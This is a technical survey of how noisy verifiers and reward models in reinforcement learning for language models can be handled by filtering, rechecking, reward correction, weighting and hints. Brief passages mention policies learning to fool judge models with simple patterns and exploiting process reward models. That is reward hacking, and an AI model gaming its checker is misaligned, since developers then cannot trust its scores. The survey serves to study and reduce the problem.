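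Extra rollouts help only with problems that sometimes pass. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that a fixed group size makes dynamic sampling discard hard problems and concentrate training on those of medium difficulty. Its method gives hard problems more samples instead. At an acceptance rate of 5%, all rollouts fail in 66% of groups of eight but in only 4% of groups of 64.

In the Big-Math data that Bay and Yearick used, Llama-3.1-8B failed all 64 attempts on 4.0% of the problems (about 8,600). Many of these problems are probably too hard for that model. Others may have wrong reference answers, or the model may have answered them correctly in a form that the checker rejects. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to read some of the rejected answers or run a different checker on them.

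A developer who drops a problem that never earns a reward loses only the chance to repair it. Repairing the second problem in the table would make it useful. Dropping the fourth problem is a greater loss because it already produces a gradient, and a filter that requires a pass rate of, say, 25% usually removes it.

### Comparing a weak model with a strong one

A second model gives some information about why a problem fails. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, used two models to filter GURU, a collection that ended up with 92,000 problems in six fields. A weak model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a strong one, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, answered every problem 16 times. The researchers dropped a problem in any of three cases:

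- The weak model passed at least 15 times, so the problem was too easy.
- The strong model never passed. They call these problems "potentially noisy", because the question may be ambiguous, have a wrong label or require tools that the model lacks.
- The weak model passed more often than the strong one. They suspect that in such cases the reference answer is wrong and the weak model memorized it from its training data.

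The second rule has the weakness described above, since a strong model also fails every time if the checker rejects its correct answers. The rule also removes some sound problems by chance. If the strong model has a 10% chance of passing on each attempt, it fails all 16 attempts on 19% of such problems.

Chance matters even more for the third rule. When both models have a true pass rate of 50%, the weak model scores higher on 43% of problems. False negatives can also make it score higher, because Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers tend to reject more of a stronger model's correct answers.

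The researchers filtered the science problems more strictly because they considered the checker, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, noisier than rule-based checking. They kept a problem only if the strong model's pass rate was at least 50 percentage points above the weak model's. Together, the pass-rate filters cut the science set from 31,700 problems to 3,600.

This rule selects for accurate grading as well as suitable difficulty. A model with a true success rate of p passes at a rate of FPR + J · p, so if the checker treats both models alike:

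measured gap = J · true gap

A measured gap of 50 points therefore requires a J of at least 0.5 on that problem, unless chance inflated the gap. This is an advantage over a simple pass rate, which false positives can raise. But when J is 0.7, a problem needs a true gap of at least 71 points to pass the filter, so the filter discards sound problems that the strong model solves 80% of the time and the weak one 20%.

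Cheng and colleagues tested their filter on mathematics, where they also dropped problems that the strong model usually solved and the weak one solved nearly as often. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps with and without filtering and took each run's best validation scores. Filtering raised accuracy on AMC problems from 52.1% to 58.4% and on AIME 2024 from 15.8% to 21.7%. It lowered accuracy on HumanEval, the programming benchmark, from 82.3% to 73.1%. On two benchmarks of questions about tables, filtering lowered one score by 3.0 points and raised the other by 3.5.

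The experiment applied all the rules together, so it doesn't show the effect of dropping "potentially noisy" problems. Cheng and colleagues attribute the losses to the harder training data, which would mean that removing easy problems caused them. A developer who tested only on mathematics would have missed the losses.

### Rollouts with middling rewards

A filter can also keep every prompt but only some of the rollouts for each. In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) observe that a reward model can be more reliable at some scores than at others. They sampled ten programs for each of HumanEval's 164 problems, grouped programs with similar rewards and calculated how many in each group were correct. Over repeated trials, the results were consistent for groups with high or low rewards but varied for those in the middle.

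Their method, PF-PPO, samples several responses to a prompt, ranks them by reward and trains on a selection. One version uses only the best response. Another draws half of its training samples from the best responses and half at random from the rest, and a third uses the best and the worst. To choose between them before training, the researchers calculated R², the coefficient of determination, on responses from the starting policy:

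R² = 1 − Σ(s − ŝ)² / Σ(s − s̄)²

Here s is the average score of a group of responses with similar rewards, ŝ is the score a straight line predicts from the group's reward, and s̄ is the mean of all the scores. An R² of 1 means the rewards predict the scores perfectly.

| Responses used for training | R² before training | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.886 | 80.2% | 75.0% | 29.8% |
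| Best only | 0.454 | 75.8% | 71.7% | 16.8% |
| Best and random | 0.922 | 82.9% | 75.9% | 33.0% |
| Best and worst | 0.952 | 82.4% | 76.2% | 30.4% |

The rule with the lowest R², training only on the best response, also performed worst. It lost most of the benefit of reinforcement learning, probably because the policy had no bad examples to contrast with the good ones. R² is a weaker guide to the other rules. Across the eleven variants for which the paper lists R², its correlation with the final HumanEval score is about 0.80, but this falls to 0.47 without the best-only rule. That list also gives the best-and-random rule an R² of 0.841 instead of 0.922. The lower value would rank it below training on everything, even though it had the highest HumanEval score.

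Dropping the middle of a range raises R² even if the reward model is equally reliable throughout, because a line fits widely separated points more easily. Some of the rise from 0.886 to 0.952 may therefore not come from better rewards.

The gains are modest, at about four more HumanEval problems and five more LeetCode problems solved than with training on all responses. On the Ape210K math benchmark, PF-PPO raised accuracy from 84.1% to 86.2% with a reward model, and from 82.1% to 83.8% with an answer-matching rule, which gives no middling scores to remove. Both Ape210K baselines used one response per prompt, so sampling several responses may explain part of the improvement.

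This kind of filter removes good answers that the reward model scored with low confidence, so they don't receive a poor reward. It doesn't remove good answers to which the model confidently gave a low score. The best-and-worst rule always keeps the lowest-ranked response in training, even if that response is good.

A second score can catch some of those confident rejections. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines an answer-matching rule with a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. The filter is meant to drop accepted answers with poor steps and rejected answers with sound steps. The second group should include false negatives and solutions that went wrong only at the end.

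Filtering the accepted answers this way and choosing randomly among the rejected ones beat GRPO for all three models tested, by 0.7 to 3.0 points on average. Using the step scores for the rejected answers as well raised one model's score by 1.1 points but lowered the other two models' scores by 0.6 and 2.7. This is weak evidence about false negatives, partly because the printed algorithm, taken literally, ranks the rejected answers in the reverse of the order described in the text.

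### Narrow votes

Test-time reinforcement learning can train a policy without an answer key. The policy answers each question many times, and every rollout that matches the most common answer earns a reward. If that answer is wrong, the rollouts that gave it are false positives and any correct rollouts are false negatives. A vote filter withholds the rewards when the most common answer has too small a lead, which leaves the group without a gradient.

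*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several filters on the same 92,160 saved responses from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 32 per question. A group is active if its rewards are mixed. The margin is the most common answer's lead over the second most common. The strictest filter does not use the margin and instead requires at least 24 votes for the most common answer.

| Filter | False positives removed | Correct rewards kept | Active groups |
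|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 2,557 |
| Margin of 8 | 67.6% | 95.6% | 1,815 |
| Margin of 10 | 74.7% | 93.9% | 1,714 |
| Margin of 12 | 76.9% | 92.1% | 1,636 |
| At least 24 votes | 87.6% | 77.2% | 1,179 |

Each increase in the margin loses more correct rewards per false positive removed. A margin of 8 loses 0.9 correct rewards for every false positive it removes. Raising the margin from 8 to 10 loses 3.5 for each additional false positive removed, and raising it from 10 to 12 loses 12.

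The share of correct rewards kept understates how much training signal these filters remove. A margin of 8 loses only 4.4% of correct rewards but 29% of active groups. Unanimous groups always pass the filter and add 32 rewards each to the total kept, but they produce no gradient. The filter removes groups in which the correct answer has a narrow lead, and those would have produced a strong gradient.

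The N · J² rule from the previous section gives a rough estimate of whether filtering is worthwhile. In the unfiltered responses, the FNR is 1.9% and the FPR 11.6%, so J is about 0.86. Under the rule, even a filter that made the rewards perfect would have to keep 75% of the groups to break even, and a margin of 8 keeps only 71%. But the rule assumes random errors, and these are systematic. When the majority is wrong, J for that question is zero or negative, and training makes the same wrong majority larger next time. A filter that breaks this cycle can help more than the rule predicts. Shen and colleagues did not train policies with the vote filters, so their table can't show whether filtering is worthwhile.

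A model trained to judge the leading answers removed 73.1% of the false positives, kept 97.9% of the correct rewards, and left 2,105 groups active. Vote counts alone are therefore not the best basis for deciding what to drop.

Removing the reward for a wrong answer also doesn't ensure that correct answers are rewarded. One question in their run asked for the sum of an equation's roots, which is 2/1005, and the policy usually answered zero. The trained model withheld the reward for zero all eight times the question came up, but it never rewarded the few correct answers. At the end of training, the policy still got the question wrong every time.

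### How filtering shifts the training data

Judges reject far more good answers on hard problems, and rules reject more answers in unusual forms. A filter that removes prompts with low pass rates therefore removes hard problems and prompts with unusual answer forms more often than others, which changes the mix of the training set as well as its size.

Suppose a pool has 800 prompts with ordinary answers, where the checker's FNR is 5%, and 200 with unusual answers, where it is 60%. The policy solves 30% of both kinds, and there are no false positives. The filter keeps a prompt if the checker accepts at least two of eight rollouts.

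| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with ordinary answers | 800 | 571 |
| Prompts with unusual answers | 200 | 50 |
| Share with unusual answers | 20% | 8% |
| Average FNR | 16% | 9% |

The average FNR falls by almost half, although the checker is no better at grading either kind of answer. The filter has mostly removed prompts that the checker grades badly, even though the policy was just as good at those. A developer who saw only the overall coverage (62%) and the lower FNR would consider this a success. Calculating coverage separately for each answer format, language and subject would reveal the shift in the mix of prompts.

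Training results suggest that such shifts matter. In the DeepScaleR runs described earlier, policies trained only on easily checked questions did worse on hard-to-check ones, though the question sets also differed in other ways. Filters based on another model can add that model's preferences. Ye and colleagues warn that if a process reward model favours certain languages or ways of reasoning, their filter may remove valid solutions that use others.

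Rewriting a problem avoids some of this loss. *DAPO* describes a training set in which every answer is an integer, so that a simple rule can check it. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, a language model changed the question to ask for a + b + c. The policy still trains on the mathematics, but not on giving the answer in its original form.

### Fixed and recalculated thresholds

The pass rates a filter uses can change even if its threshold doesn't. Cheng and colleagues measured pass rates once, with two models other than the policy, and did not update their selection afterward. This takes little compute, and the filtered data can be reused, but a problem that was too hard for the strong model stays out even if the policy later learns to solve it. Dynamic sampling and the filter of Liu and colleagues use the current policy's pass rate at every step, so a hard problem can enter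 training once the policy improves.

*ReNCE* (Zhang and Stratos, 2026) combined the two approaches. At each step, it kept prompts with at least one success in eight rollouts and a pass rate of at most 50%. Prompts outside these limits could return later, but it permanently removed any prompt with a pass rate above 80%. Permanent removal reduces sampling, but eight rollouts are too few to establish that the policy has mastered a prompt. A prompt that the policy solves 60% of the time has an 11% chance of exceeding 80% each time it is sampled, and a 43% chance of doing so at least once in five times.

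The paper also tested the effect of the upper limit on Qwen3-4B. With the paper's own training algorithm, lowering the limit from 99% to 50% raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 58.9% to 63.0%. With DAPO, the same change lowered accuracy from 61.8% to 61.5%, which is too small a difference to mean much. A threshold that works well with one algorithm may therefore not help with another.

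For filters on reward level, ranking responses is a simple way to let the cut-off move. If the policy's rewards rise during training, a fixed threshold keeps more and more responses, whereas a rule that keeps the best and worst responses to each prompt always keeps the same number. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the best-and-random and best-and-worst rules beat the corresponding fixed thresholds by 0.7 to 1.0 points on HumanEval and 0.6 to 0.8 on MBPP, a difference of one to three problems on each benchmark. However, the best-only rule scored 75.8% on HumanEval, compared with 80.5% for its fixed-threshold version.

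Rescoring samples doesn't correct a checker's repeated mistakes. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a filter that used a fixed reward model to discard poor training samples in every pass through the data. It discarded samples about as accurately in later passes as in the first, but it caught a shrinking share of the poor ones. Samples that the reward model overrated stayed in after each pass and made up a growing share of the remaining data.

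When a filter drops a problem for its low pass rate, the problem can return if the policy failed only because it lacked the skill, since the pass rate rises as the policy learns. But if the checker gives a false negative for every correct answer the policy produces, the pass rate stays at zero and the problem never returns.

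## Keeping the data: rechecking, correcting and reweighting

If a checker rejects every correct answer to a problem, a second check of the rejected answers can return the problem to training, which no filter can do. Developers can also keep the verdicts and adjust the update for the checker's error rates, give doubtful samples less weight, or help the policy find a correct answer when every answer in a group fails.

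### A second check of rejected answers

TinyV, the model that Xu and colleagues use to recheck rejected answers, is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, small enough to run alongside training. It takes the question, the reference answer and the policy's final answer, and outputs "True" or "False". It can reverse a rejection, but it can't catch a false positive because it runs only on answers that the rule rejects. The rule also extracts the final answer from the response, so TinyV can't repair a failed extraction.

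Some of its training examples came from the audit of rejected answers described earlier. For the rest, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rewrote answers using different formatting, numerical approximations or equivalent expressions, and language models then labelled them. This gave 638,000 examples, of which the researchers used 159,000, split evenly between correct and wrong answers.

TinyV added about 6% to the time per training step. A variant that wrote out an analysis before its verdict trained policies about equally well, but the run took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7.

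Rechecking with TinyV raised average accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points, as the section on training outcomes described. Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's own false positive rate is unreported. That rate matters a great deal. Suppose a rule has an FNR of 14% and no false positives, and a second model accepts 90% of the good answers the rule rejected and 10% of the bad ones. Together they have these error rates:

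FNR = 14% × 10% = 1.4%

FPR = 100% × 10% = 10%

J = 1 − 0.014 − 0.10 = 0.886

The second check removes nine in ten false negatives, yet J rises only from 0.86 to 0.886. The rule sends 14% of the good outputs to the second model but all of the bad ones, so even a modest error rate on bad outputs uses up most of the gain. If the rule makes no false positives, rechecking raises J only when:

rule's FNR × share of good rejections recovered > share of bad rejections accepted

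In the example, the second model can accept up to 12.6% of the bad answers that the rule rejected without lowering J. If the rule's FNR were 5%, the limit would be 4.5%, and the same model would lower J from 0.95 to 0.895.

The benefit also depends on how often the policy succeeds. The table shows the average difference in advantage between good and bad rollouts in groups of eight, calculated as in the section on the acceptance threshold.

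| Policy's success rate | Rule alone | Rule plus second check |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.03 | 1.89 |
| 50% | 1.61 | 1.65 |
| 90% | 1.77 | 2.06 |

On hard prompts, this second check does more harm than good. At a success rate of 10%, it recovers about 13 good outputs per 1,000 and wrongly accepts 90 bad ones. This is a problem because hard prompts are also where false negatives eliminate whole groups. A developer could use a stricter second check on prompts that the policy seldom solves.

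Huang and colleagues tested a similar hybrid, in which a model rechecks what a rule rejects. According to a survey by Gupta and Joshi, it raised accuracy by 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. But a more accurate checker doesn't always improve the policy much. In the same survey, xVerify, a model trained to compare answers, was far more accurate than Math-Verify, a common rule-based checker, but using it for the reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points.

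A second model can also introduce false positives that the policy learns to produce. In up to 77.9% of cases, simple patterns fooled models that write out a verdict, but models that output only a score resisted them well. TinyV writes out its verdict, but it receives only the final answer, which probably gives the policy fewer ways to fool it than a full response would.

### Correcting the reward on average

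A correction doesn't look for the wrongly rejected answers. It changes how much each verdict counts, so that the errors cancel out over many samples. The *backward correction*, which both Cai and colleagues and El Mansouri and colleagues use, follows from the average rewards under random errors. A good output earns FPR + J on average and a bad one earns FPR. Subtracting the FPR and dividing by J turns these averages into 1 and 0:

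corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) / J

For the judge from the background section, with an FNR of 25%, an FPR of 10% and a J of 0.65, an accepted output gets 0.9 / 0.65 = 1.38 and a rejected one gets −0.1 / 0.65 = −0.15. The averages are then:

good output: 0.75 × 1.38 − 0.25 × 0.15 = 1

bad output: 0.10 × 1.38 − 0.90 × 0.15 = 0

The correction is right only on average, because a wrongly rejected output still gets −0.15, the same as a correctly rejected one. It also gets noisier as J shrinks. With an FNR of 50% and an FPR of 40%, for example, accepted outputs get a reward of 6 and rejected ones get −4.

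The *forward correction* of Cai and colleagues needs only the FNR. It reweights the terms of the update so that their average points in the same direction as with a perfect checker. Giving accepted outputs a weight of FNR and rejected ones a weight of −(1 − FNR) has this effect:

good output: (1 − FNR) · FNR − FNR · (1 − FNR) = 0

bad output: FPR · FNR − (1 − FPR)(1 − FNR) = −J

On average, these weights have no direct effect on good outputs and make bad ones less likely, which makes the good ones more likely. The FPR affects only how strongly the weights penalize bad outputs, so the developer doesn't need to know it.

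A small model rechecks about 10% of the rule's rejections to estimate the FNR during training. Suppose the rule accepts 602 of 1,000 outputs, with no false positives, and rejects 398. The model rechecks 40 of those rejections and finds 10 correct. At that rate, the 398 rejections include about 100 false negatives, so about 702 outputs are correct and the estimated FNR is 100 / 702, or 14%. With only 40 rechecks, the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 21%, so it makes sense to pool results from many steps.

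The small model's mistakes bias the estimated FNR, and the bias is worst when the policy rarely succeeds. Suppose a rule has a true FNR of 14%, and the second model from the previous example accepts 10% of the wrong answers that the rule rejects. If the policy succeeds 70% of the time, the estimated FNR is 16%. If it succeeds 10% of the time, the estimate is 54%, because most of the rejected answers that the model calls correct are wrong.

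### Why normalization can undo a correction

GRPO's normalization cancels both corrections if it is applied after them, for the same reason that it cancels uniformly harsh marking. The backward correction only shifts and rescales every reward, and the forward weights given above are the observed reward minus a constant, 1 − FNR. In either case, the policy gets the same advantages as it would without correction.

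Gupta and Joshi describe both corrections as coming after group normalization. El Mansouri and colleagues avoid the cancellation in a different way. They correct the rewards first and then change the divisor. Instead of the standard deviation of the noisy rewards, they divide by √Z, where Z estimates the variance that error-free rewards would have had:

Z = variance of corrected rewards − [S · FNR(1 − FNR) + (1 − S) · FPR(1 − FPR)] / J²

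Here S is the group's average corrected reward. In a small group, the estimate can be negative. For example, with an FNR of 10%, an FPR of 20% and one acceptance among eight rollouts, Z is about −0.09. The algorithm then substitutes a small positive number, which can make that group's advantages very large.

Most of their experiments use Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In this variant the FPR cancels, and every corrected advantage equals the uncorrected one divided by J. With a single J for the whole run, this is the same as raising the learning rate by a factor of 1/J and multiplying the KL penalty by J. The correction therefore gives the reward more weight relative to the KL penalty, but it doesn't change which outputs the update rewards.

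### Results of the corrections

El Mansouri and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, first with artificially flipped rewards and then with two reward models. They set aside 20% of the training problems, or about 1,500, to estimate the reward models' error rates. The table shows the final accuracy with Dr. GRPO.

| Source of the rewards | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
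|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 74.3% | – | 65.7% | – |
| Random errors, FNR 20%, FPR 10% | 69.4% | 71.2% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Random errors, FNR 50%, FPR 40% | 48.4% | 56.3% | 35.0% | 38.5% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 70.9% | 73.2% | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 72.6% | 74.9% | 64.0% | 68.5% |

The correction helped in every row. The 6.7-point gain with AceMath-7B-RM is the most relevant here, because most of that model's errors were false negatives. In programming, with a reward model whose errors were mostly false positives, the gains were 1.5 points for Qwen and 0.1 for Llama.

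One result suggests that the correction does more than remove noise. Llama reached 71.0% with corrected noisy rewards, compared with 65.7% with error-free ones. The researchers suggest that the correction also acts as regularization. Rescaling may also explain the gap, because the corrected run divided its advantages by a J of 0.7, which made them larger relative to the KL penalty, while the error-free run used a J of 1. If rescaling is the reason, a developer could get much of the benefit by tuning the learning rate and the penalty, without estimating error rates.

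The results with standard GRPO have a different problem. In one comparison, the researchers corrected the rewards but kept ordinary normalization. Their own derivation shows that the correction leaves the advantages unchanged under ordinary normalization, yet accuracy with Llama3.1-8B-ORM fell from 76.5% to 72.8%. If the two runs had the same advantages, this 3.7-point gap must come mostly from chance or implementation details, though the researchers take it as evidence that the method needs both of its parts. The full correction gained 2.7 points with the same reward model and 2.8 with AceMath-7B-RM, so neither gain is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

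Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the false negatives depended on the format of the answer. With real checkers, Cai and colleagues' corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over training on a rule alone, about the same as TinyV. In their experiments, training on noisy rewards without correction also lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 73.9 to 43.9.

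### Wrong references that match the policy's mistakes

Both corrections assume that errors are random. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) took its wrong references from the model's own mistakes, so the errors were not random. According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction failed in that setting even with the true error rates.

For example, suppose 20% of the questions have a wrong reference, and on those questions the reference matches 60% of the policy's wrong answers. The checker rejects every correct answer to these questions and accepts 60% of the wrong ones, so J is −0.6. On the other questions, J is 1. If the policy does equally well on both kinds, the overall FNR is 20%, the overall FPR is 12%, and J is 0.68. The backward correction divides everything by 0.68, which strengthens the signal from 1 to 1.47 on the questions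 with correct references, but also strengthens the push toward wrong answers on the rest, from −0.6 to −0.88. A correction that uses one pair of error rates for the whole data set can't reverse the update on some questions and leave it alone on others.

Separate error rates for each question would solve this in principle. But estimating them would require trusted labels for each question, and a developer who had those labels could fix the reference instead.

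In a summary of the work, Bridgewater (2026), an investment firm that sponsored the research, reports that noisy data caused a loss of over 9% and that even current advanced algorithms failed to prevent it. Earlier work had found a loss of only 5% with answers that were supposedly all wrong, but many of those answers turned out to be correct. Rechecking the references was the only remedy that worked for Zhu and Kang.

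A wrong reference answer matters most when the policy can produce an answer that matches it. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* makes this point about noisy labels in general. If the policy never produces a matching answer, every rollout fails and the group has no gradient, so the question is wasted but doesn't reinforce the wrong answer. The paper's method replaces suspect labels with the policy's most common answer. That should work well for these wasted questions, but less well when the policy does match the wrong reference, because its most common answer may be that same wrong answer.

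### Weights instead of cut-offs

A filter gives each sample a weight of 1 or 0. The N · J² rule from the section on filter thresholds also applies to weights in between. If the noise per sample is constant and J is positive, the best weight for a batch of samples is proportional to the batch's J. In the example from that section, 1,000 samples had a J of 0.8 and another 100 had a J of 0.3.

| Treatment of the 100 doubtful samples | N · J² |
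|---|---|
| Full weight | 626 |
| Dropped | 640 |
| Weight of 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 | 649 |

The doubtful samples make the update worse at full weight but improve it at a reduced weight, so in theory a well-chosen weight is always at least as good as a filter. But the gain here is small, and a developer has to estimate J for each batch to choose the weight.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares weighting rollouts with filtering them in training that has no answer key and uses the policy's most common answer as the reference. For each rollout, a language model writes a Python program to check the solution, and an interpreter runs it. If the program's output matches the rollout's answer, the rollout gets extra weight in the vote that picks the reference.

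Suppose nine rollouts answer 12 and seven answer 15, which is correct. The programs confirm two of the nine and four of the seven. If a confirmed rollout counts five times as much as an unconfirmed one, 12 gets 17 votes and 15 gets 23, so 15 becomes the reference.

Gupta and Joshi report that only 25% to 39% of the rollouts the programs confirmed were correct. Weighting by these confirmations still beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but using them as a hard filter made training worse.

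A check with such low precision is still useful as long as confirmed rollouts are correct more often than rollouts in general, that is, as long as its J is above zero. The ordinary vote was also a weak baseline on hard problems, since the most common answer was wrong on 73% of the AIME 2024 questions.

A hard filter relies too heavily on a weak check. Suppose 12 rollouts give the correct answer and four give a wrong one, and the programs confirm only one rollout, which is wrong. A filter that counts only confirmed rollouts would make the wrong answer the reference. If a confirmed rollout instead counts as five votes and an unconfirmed one as one, the correct answer wins by 12 votes to eight.

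The principle probably carries over to an LLM judge's false negatives, though none of these experiments tested that. A developer with a rough measure of a judge's confidence could reduce the penalty for doubtful rejections instead of choosing between the full penalty and none.

### Hints for groups that fail

Some groups have no reward because the policy really did fail. A more accurate checker can't help with these groups, but Liu and colleagues recover many of them with hints. In R3S, their translation system, the policy has already solved each translated problem at least once while reasoning in English, but it may still fail all six times when it has to reason in another language, such as Korean.

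When that happens, the system takes a correct English solution from the earlier step and cuts it off at the end of a sentence, after about 200 tokens. The policy then answers the problem six more times in Korean with this opening as a hint. All six attempts get the same hint, so their rewards are comparable. If at least one is correct, the new group replaces the failed one in training. Otherwise, the system discards it.

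With hints, both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B produced a correct answer for about 70% to 80% of the failed groups. This share stayed fairly steady during training, while the share of groups that failed without a hint first rose and then fell. The early rise probably came from better translations, which let more hard problems through to this stage.

In the ablation with Qwen3-1.7B, hints raised the score by 2.4 points without the filter (from 44.1% to 46.5%) and by 1.6 points with it. The test questions had no hints, so the policy had learned something it could use without them. Hint length made little difference, with scores of 46.9%, 47.4% and 47.1% for hints of about 100, 200 and 400 tokens.

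Used alone, the hints gained 0.7 points more than the filter, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Hints also don't help when the judge rejects every good answer to a problem, because they only produce more good answers for it to reject. Before using hints, a developer should recheck some of the failed answers to find out whether they are wrong.

Another way to use failed groups is to score the steps of each solution. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that does this with a process reward model, which it uses only when every rollout in a group fails. This avoided the exploitation that occurred when the same kind of model supplied the reward for every group.

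### Costs and tested errors

| Method | Extra cost | Errors in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| TinyV | About 6% more time per step, plus training the model | A rule's false negatives in mathematics |
| Hybrid of rule and model | 25.7% more training time | A rule's false negatives |
| Backward correction | Labelled examples to estimate both error rates | Random flips; errors of reward models |
| Forward correction | Rechecking about 10% of rejections | Random and format-dependent errors; failed on wrong references |
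| Weighted votes | Writing and running a program for each rollout | Wrong majority answers, with no answer key |
| Hints | Six more responses for each failed group | The policy's real failures, not checker errors |

If compute is the limit, rechecking uses compute that could have gone into more training. By the N · J² rule, a method that adds 6% to the compute has to raise J by about 3% to make up for it. The hypothetical second check at the start of this section, which raised J from 0.86 to 0.886, would be just enough. A method that adds 25.7% would have to raise J from 0.86 to 0.96. The rule leaves out the lasting damage from systematic errors, so a recheck that recovers a whole class of rejected answers can help more than this calculation implies.

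Which labels you recheck can also matter more than how many. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers trained a policy on its own majority answers and obtained correct labels for 20% of the problems. This prevented training from collapsing when they chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

No published work tests any of the six methods on false negatives from an LLM judge that grades open-ended answers. Rechecking is the easiest to adapt, since a second judge can review the first one's rejections. But it recovers few good answers if both judges reject them for the same reasons. The second judge is also more likely to accept bad answers when it has no answer key.
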